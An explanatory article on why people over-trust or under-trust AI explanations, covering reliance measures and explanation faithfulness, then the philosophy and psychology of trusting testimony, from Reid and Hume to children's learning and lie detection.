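# Over-trust and under-trust of AI explanations

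## Trust, reliance and the kinds of explanation AI systems give

When an AI system gives reasons for its answers, people may over-trust it, expecting it to be right more often than it is, or under-trust it, expecting it to be right less often than it is. The reasons can be a paragraph of text, a coloured patch on a medical scan or a figure for how certain the system is. Designers add them so that people can judge an answer before acting on it, but reasons can also persuade people of an answer without helping them judge it. Which of these happens depends partly on people's habits. They readily believe what others tell them, treat talking machines somewhat like people, and see patterns that are not there.

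A reader might ask an AI fact-checker whether a windmill could spin until it falls apart without ever producing the energy that went into building it. The fact-checker returns the verdict "False", with a certainty of 31% and a few numbered reasons. According to these, the claim is based on a misquotation. The original passage said that a badly placed windmill may never generate that much energy, but that one on a good site could do so in three years or less. This explanation sounds specific and answers the claim, but the stated certainty is low. The reader can open two source documents or accept the verdict as it stands.

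*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this case and seven others on 208 people recruited online. The system's verdict was wrong in half of the cases. For each case, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used 73% of the right verdicts but also 36% of the wrong ones, so they could tell good advice from bad only to some extent.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

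Engineers encountered over-trust and under-trust in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) classified how operators treat automation. Use is voluntarily switching an automated system on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, for instance by no longer monitoring it. Disuse is neglecting it, commonly because of frequent false alarms. *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004), gives an example of misuse and one of disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

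Misuse and disuse are behaviours, and the same behaviour can have different causes, so Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system recommends. In their model, beliefs about a system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action unless something prevents it, which often happens. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

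Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the system: how capable it is at the task. Calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness. If a fact-checker is right five times in ten, someone who expects it to be right nine times in ten over-trusts it. If those numbers are reversed, the person under-trusts it. But good overall calibration is of limited help to a reader in the windmill example, who can know exactly how often a system errs without knowing which of its answers are wrong. For a related reason, Lee and See added "resolution" to calibration, meaning how finely a person's trust follows differences in what the system can do.

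### Right and wrong advice, accepted and rejected

For a single piece of advice there are four possible outcomes.

| | The person accepts it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Discrimination is the ability to accept right advice more often than wrong advice. Its simplest measure is the difference between the two acceptance rates. In the windmill study, participants accepted right advice 73% of the time and wrong advice 36% of the time, a difference of 37 percentage points. An explanation can change discrimination without changing people's general willingness to accept advice, and vice versa.

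Suppose an AI advises people on yes-or-no questions, so anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. Without an explanation, people accept 70% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice. Adding an explanation that makes all advice more convincing, whether right or wrong, raises both rates by 10 points, to 80% and 50%, so the gap is still 30 points. The table gives the number of correct decisions in 100 cases. Its last column shows the result for an explanation that helps people tell right advice from wrong, so that they accept 80% of right advice and only 30% of wrong advice.

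| The AI is right in | No explanation (70% and 40%) | Everything more convincing (80% and 50%) | Better discrimination (80% and 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 cases | 68 | 74 | 78 |
| 50 of 100 cases | 65 | 65 | 75 |
| 40 of 100 cases | 64 | 62 | 74 |

Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *h* the acceptance rate for right advice and *f* the acceptance rate for wrong advice. The share of correct decisions is *a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *f*). If an explanation adds the same amount *d* to both acceptance rates, that share changes by *d* × (2*a* − 1), so the explanation increases correct decisions when the AI is right more than half the time and reduces them when it is right less than half the time. For example, if an explanation adds 10 percentage points to both rates and the AI is 80% accurate, an experimenter will find six more correct decisions per hundred. The experimenter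 may conclude that the explanation helped people judge the advice, but it only made them more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong.

In the middle row, people make 35 mistakes both with and without the explanation. Without it, they reject 15 right answers and accept 20 wrong ones; with it, they reject 10 right answers and accept 25 wrong ones. The explanation leaves accuracy unchanged but replaces some under-reliance with over-reliance, which matters a good deal if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticizes evaluations that report only accuracy and agreement with the AI for obscuring this kind of shift. It proposes using signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how well an observer tells a signal from noise. The theory gives one number for the observer's sensitivity and another for the threshold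 of evidence at which the observer says yes.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the same theory to advice-taking. Their measure of discrimination, *d′*, is the difference between the two acceptance rates after each is converted to a position on a normal curve. By this measure, the convincing explanation in the table slightly improves discrimination, from about 0.78 to 0.84. Their model still supports the same conclusion, that taking more advice improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person and can worsen them when it is less accurate.

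*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three standards that researchers might use to judge whether people rely too much on a system's advice. By the first, reliance is excessive if people accept advice more often than the system is right. By the second, it is excessive if they accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones. The third makes the same comparison but counts only advice that could have changed the result, meaning wrong suggestions to people who would have been right alone and right suggestions to people who would have been wrong. These standards give different results for the people in the first column of figures. They accept 64 of 100 answers from the system that is right 80 times, which is too few by the first standard, and 52 from the system that is right 40 times, which is too many. By the second standard, they do not over-rely on either system.

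People can accept an AI's advice as often as it is right and still make poor decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They are always right if they reject only wrong advice, but right only a third of the time if they reject only right advice. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They compare each participant with a hypothetical decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but always perceives correctly whether the AI or the human is more likely to be right. The gap between their scores measures how much the participant loses by misjudging when to follow the AI. Any remaining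 gap to the best attainable score comes from relying on the AI too much or too little overall.

### What a trust questionnaire leaves out

Many experiments ask participants to rate how much they trust the system. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that also recorded what people did with the advice, and they argue that ratings cannot replace these records. A person may rate a system highly because it agrees with them, even on points where both are wrong. Another may distrust a system but follow it because the situation requires it. A rating also covers the whole system, whereas over-reliance and under-reliance happen case by case, so two participants can give the same rating even if one caught most of the system's errors and the other caught none.

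In the windmill study, which measured both trust and reliance, Warren and colleagues report a correlation of 0.425 between trust ratings and use of the AI's verdicts, so trust accounts for about 18% of the variation in reliance. That figure needs caution because the preprint also gives a negative correlation within each of its three experimental groups. This is very hard to reconcile with a positive correlation overall, since the groups barely differed in average trust or reliance. Questionnaires are still a reasonable way to measure an attitude, and Lee and See cite many studies in which people tended to rely on the automation they trusted. But a questionnaire cannot show whether people relied on the right answers.

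Counting how often people accept an AI's advice can overstate its influence. Someone who already believed that the windmill claim was false may have accepted the verdict "False" without being influenced by the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore excludes every case in which the person's first answer matched the advice. This requires experimenters to ask for an answer before they show the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies in the review did. The exclusion changes the numbers a great deal. Berger and colleagues looked only at disagreements across ten sets of data and found that people took up correct advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. The windmill study's figures of 73% and 36% include readers who would have given the same answer without the AI.

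Researchers have not agreed on how to count over-reliance. Ten of the 22 studies used an older method, which counts a person as over-relying if they start wrong, receive wrong advice and stay wrong. Ten used a newer method that excludes such cases. The denominators also vary. One formula in the review divides the number of times people gave up a right first answer for wrong advice by the number of times they initially disagreed with the AI. A person who gives way to every wrong suggestion can therefore get a low over-reliance score if the AI is seldom wrong. Because of these differences, two published rates of over-reliance may not be comparable. Almost all of this work also concerns tasks with a fixed right answer. Raees and Papangelis note that the output of generative AI often has none, and that a reader may accept half of a long reply and discard the rest. The four outcomes do not cover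 such partial acceptance.

### Kinds of explanation

A confidence figure is the least a system can show beside its answer. Some researchers would not call it an explanation, because it gives a degree of certainty but no reason. The 31% in the windmill case came from how evenly a language model divided its probability between "True" and "False". Warren and colleagues' "no explanation" condition only restated the verdict and gave this figure.

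A heatmap colours the parts of the input that most affected the answer. In a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, whose data Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fakes by paid writers. Some participants saw the words of the review shaded or highlighted. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to obtain the scores behind such a display. The most direct is to delete a word and run the model again. If the estimated probability of a fake falls from 90% to 60% when "luxurious" is deleted, that word mattered a lot. Another method averages each word's contribution over many combinations of the other words. A third fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one on inputs similar to this one.

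A factor list does the same for information that comes in named fields. A lender's program that rejects an application might list heavy existing debt first and short employment second, and show that the applicant's income counted slightly in their favour.

Some explanations show similar cases for the user to compare with the current one. Some of Lai and Tan's participants saw other hotel reviews as examples beside the one they had to judge. A doctor might similarly see earlier photographs of skin lesions, each with its confirmed diagnosis, and decide whether the patient's lesion resembles them.

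A written rationale is an explanation in ordinary sentences, usually from a language model, such as the paragraph about the misquoted passage on windmills. Unlike a heatmap, it can include anything that can be put into words. Sun, who also worked on the windmill study, points out that written rationales are easier to understand because they aren't limited to the words of the input.

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model produces before its final answer. For example, a model might be asked whether a train that leaves at 9:40 and takes two hours and 35 minutes arrives by noon. It may first write that 9:40 plus 2:35 is 12:15, which is after noon, and then answer "No". Users often see a summary of the trace, which is one step further removed from the model's computation than the trace itself.

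### Faithfulness and plausibility

Any of these displays can look convincing. Sun distinguishes plausibility (whether an explanation seems coherent and understandable to people) from faithfulness (whether it reflects the process that produced the answer). A third property, utility, is whether the explanation helps its reader do what they set out to do, such as decide correctly.

The hotel review study shows how much the first two can differ. The system gave each word a fixed weight and added up the weights. A heatmap of those weights shows the calculation itself, so it is about as faithful as an explanation can be. But Lai and Tan also showed some participants a random heatmap, which looked like an explanation but carried no information about the system.

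The question is harder with language models, because there is no short list of weights to report. To get written reasons for the verdicts, Warren and colleagues instructed a model to justify each one from the evidence. They then lightly edited the text and made sure it always opened by presenting what followed as the parts of the evidence "with the most impact" on the verdict. Those passages may have had the most impact, but asking for a justification cannot establish this, since a model can produce a good justification for a verdict it reached in some other way.

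This matters most when the system is wrong for a bad reason. For example, a fact-checker might mark nearly any claim containing a percentage as false. A faithful explanation would show that the verdict was based on the percentage, and the reader would see that this is a bad reason and discard the verdict. A fluent paragraph about the evidence would hide the fault and would probably make readers more likely to accept both right and wrong verdicts, as in the middle column of the table.

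An unfaithful rationale can still be useful. The reader of the windmill paragraph can open the source, find the quotation and see whether it supports the verdict, however the model reached it. This may be enough to judge that one verdict. It helps much less in deciding whether to believe the fact-checker about the next claim, because that depends on how the system reaches its verdicts. Experimenters have begun to allow for this difference. Raees and Papangelis describe work by Morrison and colleagues that treats the correctness of the explanation separately from that of the advice, since correct advice can come with a wrong explanation and vice versa.

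Reasoning traces are the easiest kind of explanation to mistake for a complete record of what happened, because the text comes before the answer and can influence it. A trace can still leave out other things that influenced the answer. There is no agreed test for this, and part of Sun's thesis examines whether the existing measures of faithfulness for such traces are reliable. If researchers with access to the model have trouble telling whether a trace is faithful, an ordinary reader cannot tell by reading it. When there is also no source to check, or no time to check it, the reader can judge only by how plausible the reasons seem and by their opinion of whoever gave them.

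## Why learning depends on believing what others say

People judge most claims by how plausible they sound and who makes them. Few people have checked that Antarctica exists, and nobody can confirm their own date of birth from memory. Philosophers call what other people tell us testimony, whether it is a parent's remark, a witness's statement in court or an encyclopedia entry. Credulity is a readiness to believe testimony without independent evidence. A person with no credulity could hardly begin to learn, although the word usually implies a fault.

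### Reid's principle of credulity and Hume's demand for evidence

The Scottish philosopher David Hume accepted that people need testimony. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes his remark that no kind of reasoning is more common or more useful. Hume thought that testimony justifies belief in the same way that smoke justifies belief in a fire. People have found that reports usually match the facts, so they infer that the next report probably will too. On this view, people should trust a report as much as past experience supports, and trust it less if it describes something that experience counts against, such as a miracle.

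Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid thought that trust comes before any such experience. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), he described two natural dispositions that fit together. The first is to speak the truth, and Reid claimed that even the greatest liars tell a hundred truths for every lie. The second is to believe what others tell us, which he called the principle of credulity. He wrote that this tendency is "unlimited in children, until they meet with instances of deceit and falsehood" (quoted in Diller, 2010, *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity*), and that it then weakens but stays strong throughout life.

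Reid's main argument is that trust cannot come from reasoning and experience, because children are the most trusting and experience makes people more careful. If it did, small children would believe almost nothing, and the most experienced adults would believe the most, because they could find the most reasons for believing. Reid also imagined a hearer who leaned towards neither belief nor disbelief and so had to test every statement before accepting it. Most people could not find reasons for a thousandth of what they hear, and a child like this would be unteachable. Trust also cannot begin with a promise to be honest, because nobody can rely on a promise without already trusting the speaker to mean it.

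These arguments explain where trust comes from better than they show that it is justified. A child could be born trusting and still have no good reason to trust. Reid accepted that adults should use evidence about speakers, and he thought testimony could become almost irresistible when many witnesses have nothing to gain and cannot have agreed on a story beforehand. So he and Hume differ mainly about a hearer who has no evidence either way. Hume thought such a person has no grounds for belief, while Reid thought belief is the natural starting point and that people need a reason to give it up.

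### A default right to believe, or a need for reasons

Philosophers still disagree about when a hearer may believe a speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls Hume's side reductionism, because it reduces testimony to perception, memory and inference. On this view, a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately depend on testimony. Non-reductionists, who follow Reid, hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is reason for doubt.

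In *Testimony* (1992), the philosopher C. A. J. Coady asked how anyone could collect the evidence of reliability that Hume's account requires. Someone who asks Bill whether Alice was right must first know that Bill is reliable, and asking Carly about Bill only raises the same question about Carly. Checking everything in person would avoid this problem, but nobody has time to confirm enough history, medicine and biology to judge how reliable testimony about them is. Humanity has far more experience than any one person, but each person learns of it mostly through testimony. As Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony* explains, Coady concluded that testimony is a source of knowledge in its own right, much like perception or memory.

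Coady also argued that testimony could not be mostly false. Suppose explorers meet a people whose statements have no connection with the facts. The explorers hear the same word beside a tree, beside a river and in an empty field, so they cannot work out what it means or even tell that anyone is making a statement. A shared language therefore requires people to say true things fairly often. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* calls this the argument from comprehensibility. It works best for simple reports about things in plain view, because people who spoke truly about trees could keep a shared language even if they were wrong about medicines.

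In "Content Preservation" (1993), Tyler Burge argued that reason itself gives people a default right to accept what they understand and what someone presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. He held that a message that makes sense probably comes from a rational being, and that rational beings are generally a source of truth. One objection is that a lie makes just as much sense as a true statement. Burge replied that lying may serve the liar's interests but conflicts with one of the main functions of reason, which is to present the truth. Even if he is right, his reply doesn't establish how often people lie.

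Elizabeth Fricker took the other side in "Against Gullibility" (1994). She thought a hearer should ask whether a particular speaker is likely to be honest and well informed about the subject, rather than whether testimony in general is reliable, because testimony covers such different things. Most people are reliable about which music they like and much less so about politics. If a friend says he has a new puppy, the hearer may know that he has been right about such things before, and can also go and look. Judging speakers individually avoids Coady's circle, because the hearer can confirm one friend's record without asking anybody else.

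Fricker objects that the default right permits too much. A reader may have no particular reason to doubt an anonymous blog, but believing it on that basis seems careless. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey in which someone sees aliens drop a notebook. It is written in what looks like English and says that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder doesn't know whether the aliens are honest, or whether their words mean what they would in English. The finder has no specific reason to doubt the notebook, but believing it would be irrational.

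Fricker's own view has trouble with ordinary cases. Suppose a traveller in an unfamiliar country asks a passer-by for directions and is told that the hotel is three blocks away. Most people would say that the traveller may believe this, despite knowing nothing about the passer-by. The philosopher Tim Kenyon answers that the situation provides reasons to believe it, and the traveller may well know that strangers seldom gain anything by lying about a hotel. But if such general reasons are enough, the two sides will give the same advice in most everyday situations. They still differ over the blog, where the reader knows neither the writer nor the writer's motives.

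### Why the argument from children does not settle the matter for adults

Young children are the hardest case for the view that people should have reasons to trust a speaker before believing what they say. A three-year-old has not lived long enough to confirm that her parents are usually right, and they taught her much of the language she would need to question them. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2019) gives the example of someone who points at an unfamiliar flower and calls it a "gorgeous sobralia". The listener can infer that "sobralia" names this kind of flower only by assuming that the speaker is honest and knows about flowers. A child who refused to assume this until she had checked the speaker would not learn the word, and she would need language to check many speakers.

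Diller extends this argument to perception. He argues that judging a carpet to be blue requires language, and that nobody learns a language without also picking up beliefs about the world from other people. This is doubtful for perception in general, since a child can presumably see that a cup is empty before knowing the word "empty". The argument is more convincing when applied to checking what people say, because a person has to understand a statement before checking it.

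Fricker replied in 1995 that children who are still learning may simply trust their parents, but adults know enough about people and the world to need reasons for believing what others say. Reid's own comparison supports her. He likened children's reliance on the reason of others to infants being carried, which they no longer need once they can walk.

Her reply shows that children's need to trust what others say does not by itself entitle adults to do the same. But adults still depend on testimony. An adult who trusts a doctor because of her medical degree learned from other people what the degree means and that universities do not give it to everyone. If reasons for trust must never ultimately rest on testimony, adults have few of them. Adults can, however, compare a new claim with the many beliefs they already hold, and so notice when a speaker contradicts something well established. How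 well this works depends on whether the people who taught them those beliefs were mostly right.

### What children copy and whom they believe

Children in one experiment copied an adult even when copying was wasteful. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (2005), Horner and Whiten showed a puzzle box to 12 young chimpanzees and 16 children of about four. The adult pushed a stick into a hole at the top, then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward. The first step was useless because a barrier under the top hole kept the stick away from the reward. Each chimpanzee and child saw the demonstration with an opaque box and with a transparent one that revealed the barrier.

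Six of the chimpanzees started with the opaque box and put a median of 59% of their stick insertions into the useless top hole. This fell to 6% when they moved to the transparent box. The other six started with the transparent box, where the median was zero. It rose only to 8% with the opaque box, probably because they remembered what they had learned. Separate tests confirmed that the chimpanzees understood that a tool has to touch a reward to move it and a clear barrier prevents this. The children copied the useless step with both boxes.

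Psychologists call this over-imitation. A child may do it because she believes that the step matters, or because she thinks that copying is the point of the game. Children in a pilot study told Horner and Whiten that the game was about copying, so in the main experiment the adult told the children to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, a sticker, and left the room. The children may still have felt that there was a proper way to do it, and Horner and Whiten suggest that children are more susceptible than chimpanzees to cultural conventions. In *The Hidden Structure of Overimitation* (2007), Lyons, Young and Keil trained children to identify pointless actions and told them to leave these out, but the children went on copying them. This suggests that the children copied at least partly because they took the adult's deliberate actions to be necessary.

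Over-imitation wastes a few seconds with a puzzle box, but it is a sensible habit for a child learning to cook or tie a knot. She usually cannot see why each step is there, and a step that looks useless may be the one that makes food safe. *Trust and Testimony in Social Learning* connects the habit with the theory of natural pedagogy, which holds that children treat an adult who is visibly teaching them as a source that needs no further checking. This makes learning faster, but it also makes the child likely to accept the teacher's mistakes.

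Speech is especially hard for young children to disbelieve. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, Jaswal, Croft and colleagues (2010) hid a sticker from three-year-olds. An adult then misled the children about where it was, telling some of them the wrong place and marking it with an arrow for others. All of them looked in the wrong place at first. The children who saw the arrow soon learned to search in the other place, while those who heard the adult speak kept believing her. In a second experiment, the adult misled more children when they could both see and hear her than when they could only hear her.

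The arrow result does not show that children learned to distrust the person who misled them, because a child who avoids a misleading signal may still trust whoever uses it. Mascaro and Sperber suspected that the children had kept their trust and changed their minds about what the arrow meant. To test this, they asked 25 three- and four-year-olds to find a pompom in one of two boxes. A puppet, which the experimenter described as mean, always put a paper marker on the empty box. Children chose the marked box in 62% of the first two trials and 16% of the last two. Then a nice puppet, which the experimenter said wanted to help, used the same marker. If the children had learned to distrust the mean puppet, they should have gone back to the marked box. They chose it only 20% of the time, compared with 62.5% among children who had met only the nice puppet. They seemed to have learned that the marker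 meant "empty", although a simpler explanation is that they avoided it out of habit after nine rounds of feedback.

Children are more discerning when two speakers disagree. Koenig and Harris, in *Preschoolers Mistrust Ignorant and Inaccurate Speakers* (2005), tested 119 three- and four-year-olds in three experiments. In the first, one adult named familiar objects correctly and another named them wrongly. The two then gave conflicting names for an object the child had never seen. Four-year-olds preferred to ask the adult who had been right before and accepted her name for the new object. Three-year-olds did not show this preference. But in the second experiment, both age groups preferred a speaker who knew the names of things to one who admitted not knowing them.

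A child who hears two speakers can reject one by believing the other, but a child who hears only one has to reject the claim without replacing it or work out the truth for herself. Mascaro and Sperber report that three-year-olds still believed a single speaker after hearing that he always lied, but four-year-olds did not. Four-year-olds still believed a speaker who did not want to help them, but five-year-olds did not. Children also begin to mistrust rivals in a competitive game at around age five, according to *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests*.

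Some of what looks like belief may be politeness or obedience. In *The Quest for Truth*, some children tested an adult's surprising claim, found it was false and still said they agreed with it. This happened with 29% to 43% of those who tested the claim, depending on which kind of experimenter they met. Politeness or obedience is a less likely explanation in the sticker searches, because a child who searched in the wrong place lost the sticker, but many studies only ask children whom they agree with.

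Clément (2010), in *To Trust or not to Trust*, argues that both sides in the philosophical dispute assume too readily that children are gullible. Non-reductionists use this gullibility as a model for everyone, while reductionists treat it as an exception. The research he reviews suggests that even very young children reject some doubtful or contradictory statements, although they cannot give reasons for accepting the rest. This is closer to Reid's position than to Hume's, except that the trust children start with has some limits early on. Children also get better at choosing between speakers before they are good at doubting a single speaker.

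### Whether understanding a statement means believing it

Adults can suspend judgement, but the psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued in *How Mental Systems Believe* (1991) that they do so only after a moment of belief. He contrasted Descartes's view that people understand a statement before deciding whether to accept it with Spinoza's view that understanding a statement includes accepting it. On Spinoza's view, disbelief takes a second step and extra effort, so a tired or distracted person should tend to keep believing false statements.

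Gilbert, Krull and Malone tested whether people first believe a statement and reject it only in a second step in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (1990). People read statements about the meaning of supposed Hopi words, such as that a "monishna" is a star, and then saw the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded just afterwards, and they had to press a button. This interruption hardly affected their memory of the true statements, which they later identified correctly 58% of the time, compared with 55% without the tone. For false statements, correct answers fell from 55% to 35%, and people more often remembered them as true, as one would expect if the tone had stopped them from taking the second step.

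Hasson, Simmons and Todorov challenged this reading in *Believe It or Not* (2005). They pointed out that false statements of the kind Gilbert used leave people with almost nothing to remember, because a monishna that is not a star could be anything else. Other statements are informative when false. Someone who learns that "my neighbour owns a television" is false can easily picture a home without one. In their first experiment, an interruption only made people forget that a statement was false when its falsehood was uninformative. If people first believed every statement and needed extra effort to reject it, the interruption should have had the same effect on the informative ones.

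Their second experiment tested what people do when they do not know whether a statement is true. After each statement, participants had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was a word. When the string was a word that the statement implied, they recognised it faster if they had learned that the statement was true than if it was false or they did not know. If they had believed every statement on reading it, they should have responded as quickly after statements of unknown truth as after true ones.

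So people can understand a statement without believing it, and Gilbert's strong claim is probably wrong. A weaker version still holds, because distraction did make people forget that some statements were false, and people who forget a correction can be left with a false belief. The experiments by Hasson and colleagues also don't show how often people suspend belief when nobody has asked whether a statement is true.

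### Truth-default theory

Timothy Levine, who studies deception, argues in *Truth-Default Theory* (2014) that in ordinary conversation people believe others without asking themselves whether they should. They do not consider that a speaker might be lying until something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive for lying, a nervous manner, an inconsistency, a conflict with known facts or a warning from somebody else. Even then, they go back to believing the speaker unless they have enough evidence of a lie. This theory does not depend on Gilbert's, because a person could understand a sentence without believing it and still come to believe it a moment later out of habit.

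Levine thinks that believing others by default is useful because most people are honest most of the time. In *The Prevalence of Lying in America* (2010), Serota, Levine and Boster asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The average was 1.65, but about 60% reported none, and about 5% told nearly half of all the lies. Some respondents may have answered dishonestly, but if the pattern is roughly right, a person who trusts everybody will seldom be wrong about most people and will often be wrong about a few.

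People are also poor at detecting lies when they try. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments with more than 24,000 participants, who judged 54% of statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of true statements as true and 47% of lies as lies. If 90% of statements were true, people with these rates would be right only about 60% of the time, because they would doubt so many true statements. Someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. If half of the statements were lies, that person would be right half the time, slightly less often than the participants were.

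This comparison supports Levine and counts against Fricker, who wants hearers to look out for signs of dishonesty. But in most of these experiments, people could judge a stranger only by voice and manner. In ordinary life they can check records or ask somebody who was there, and Levine thinks this kind of evidence exposes more lies than a speaker's manner does. Psychologists call the checks that people apply to claims and speakers epistemic vigilance, and Hugo Mercier argues that these checks make adults much less gullible than they are reputed to be. Levine's theory also deals only with honesty. A reliable source must be well informed too, and a person who has correctly ruled out lying may forget to check for that.

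### When checking is worth the cost

A habit can be worth having even if it regularly causes mistakes. Reid described a child who avoids fire after a burn and, by the same habit of mind, runs away from the surgeon who inoculated him. The child is better off making the mistake about the surgeon than losing his fear of fire. The same reasoning applies to trust, and simple arithmetic shows when it is better to believe without checking.

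Let *p* be the probability that a source is right, *L* the loss from believing something false and *k* the effort of checking, measured in the same units as *L*. Believing without checking leads to an average loss of (1 − *p*) × *L*. Checking takes effort *k* every time but, if the check is perfect, prevents any false belief. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if (1 − *p*) × *L* is greater than *k*.

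Suppose a person loses 10 points for a false belief and 1 point for checking. If the source is right 95% of the time, the average loss from believing without checking is 0.05 × 10, or 0.5 points. This is less than 1, so it is better to believe. If the source is right 80% of the time, the average loss is 0.2 × 10, or 2 points, so it is better to check. The two choices are equal at 90%. If the loss for a false belief rises to 100 points, it is better to check even a source that is right 95% of the time.

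Real checks catch only a share *c* of the errors, so a check is worth making when *c* × (1 − *p*) × *L* is greater than *k*. For the source that is right 80% of the time, with *k* = 1, a check has to catch more than half of the errors to be worth making. A small child can catch very few errors, and each check takes her a great deal of effort, so believing her parents is usually the best she can do. As she grows up, *c* rises and *k* falls. By this arithmetic, Fricker is right to expect more of adults, but only where they have a check that works and takes little enough effort.

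The rule works badly for anyone who overestimates *p*. A person who thinks a source is right 95% of the time will not check it. If it is right only 80% of the time, that person loses 2 per claim on average, when checking would have reduced the loss to 1. Without checks, the overestimate may also last a long time, because many false beliefs have no consequences that the believer would notice. The opposite error does less harm in this example. Someone who thinks the better source is right only 80% of the time loses 1 per claim by checking, to avoid an average loss of 0.5.

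A dishonest source causes a different problem, because it can choose when to be wrong. Suppose a buyer asks a car dealer 20 questions, and checking each answer costs 1. A false answer to any of 19 minor questions would cost the buyer 5, and a false answer about whether the car has been in a crash would cost 105, so the average is 10. The dealer lies only about the crash, so he is right 95% of the time. A buyer who uses the averages expects to lose 0.5 per question, which is less than the cost of a check, so he doesn't check. He then loses 105, when checking all 20 answers would have cost 20. The buyer would do better to consider the crash question separately, since its expected loss is 0.05 × 105, or 5.25, well above the cost of a check. But a clever dealer will tell the lie that costs the most to check, and a long run of honest answers to easy questions makes the buyer more likely to believe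 it.

The arithmetic also leaves out other people, and a policy that is sensible for each person can be very wasteful for the group. Suppose 1,000 people rely on the same source, which is right 95% of the time. Each would lose 0.5 on average by believing a claim and 1 by checking it, so nobody checks, and together they lose an average of 500 per claim. If one person checked and told the others, the group would lose only 1, plus whatever it took to spread the news.

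Shared errors also make it harder to check a claim by asking somebody else. If two people each make mistakes 5% of the time, independently of each other, they will both be wrong only once in 400 cases, so their agreement is strong evidence. If both are repeating the same source, they will be wrong together once in 20 cases, and the second opinion adds nothing. This is why Reid wanted witnesses who could not have agreed on their testimony beforehand. Someone who hears the same claim from ten friends may have ten pieces of evidence or only one, and the friends may not know which.

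## How people decide whom to believe, and why AI explanations pass the test

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people constantly monitor speakers and claims, usually without noticing. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust strangers not to walk into them but still keep track of where everyone is going and pay more attention if somebody looks careless or aggressive.

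This account conflicts with theories such as Levine's, in which people believe others by default. Sperber and colleagues ask how anyone would notice a reason for suspicion without already being on the lookout. Levine could reply that people notice a loud noise without listening for one, and might notice signs of a lie in the same way. So the two sides differ mainly over how much people monitor in the background. Sperber and colleagues admit that several of their assumptions are speculative.

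### Competence, goodwill, fit and argument

A reliable speaker has to know the truth and be willing to share it, so people look for both competence and goodwill. Either can vary with the subject and the situation. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, who is a good source on Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Judging each speaker this precisely takes effort, and people often settle for a general impression. Sperber and colleagues also describe a study by Willis and Todorov in which people rated the trustworthiness of faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second. These ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit, but the correlation doesn't show that such quick impressions are accurate.

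People also compare a claim with what they already believe. Understanding a sentence brings related beliefs to mind, so the hearer can notice a conflict with little extra effort. The hearer then has to doubt either the speaker or the earlier belief. Most hearers would reject a drunk's report of a white elephant around the corner, but would believe a man who looks 22 and says he is 29. This check is easy because it uses only the few beliefs that come to mind, so it can miss a conflict with something else the hearer knows.

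A speaker who expects doubt can offer an argument. Suppose Andy thinks that his friend Steve has no girlfriend. Barbara disagrees and points out that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately, which Andy may have noticed himself. Andy can now reach her conclusion without having to trust her much. Mercier and Sperber think that human reasoning exists mainly so that speakers can produce arguments to convince others and hearers can evaluate them. This would explain why people find reasons for their own side so much more easily than reasons against it. Such one-sided arguments are risky mainly when the hearer can't examine them well.

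An AI explanation gives readers reasons to accept an answer they might not accept on its own. Their protection against a bad answer is being able to see what is wrong with those reasons.

### Mercier's case against gullibility

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argues that people are more often too stubborn than too gullible. His argument is partly evolutionary. If speakers could easily mislead hearers, hearers would do better to stop listening, and communication would break down. He also cites evidence that mass persuasion usually fails. For example, in a 2018 meta-analysis, Kalla and Broockman estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, about zero effect on how Americans vote in general elections. In experiments on advice, people who make an estimate and then see someone else's typically move only about a third of the way towards it.

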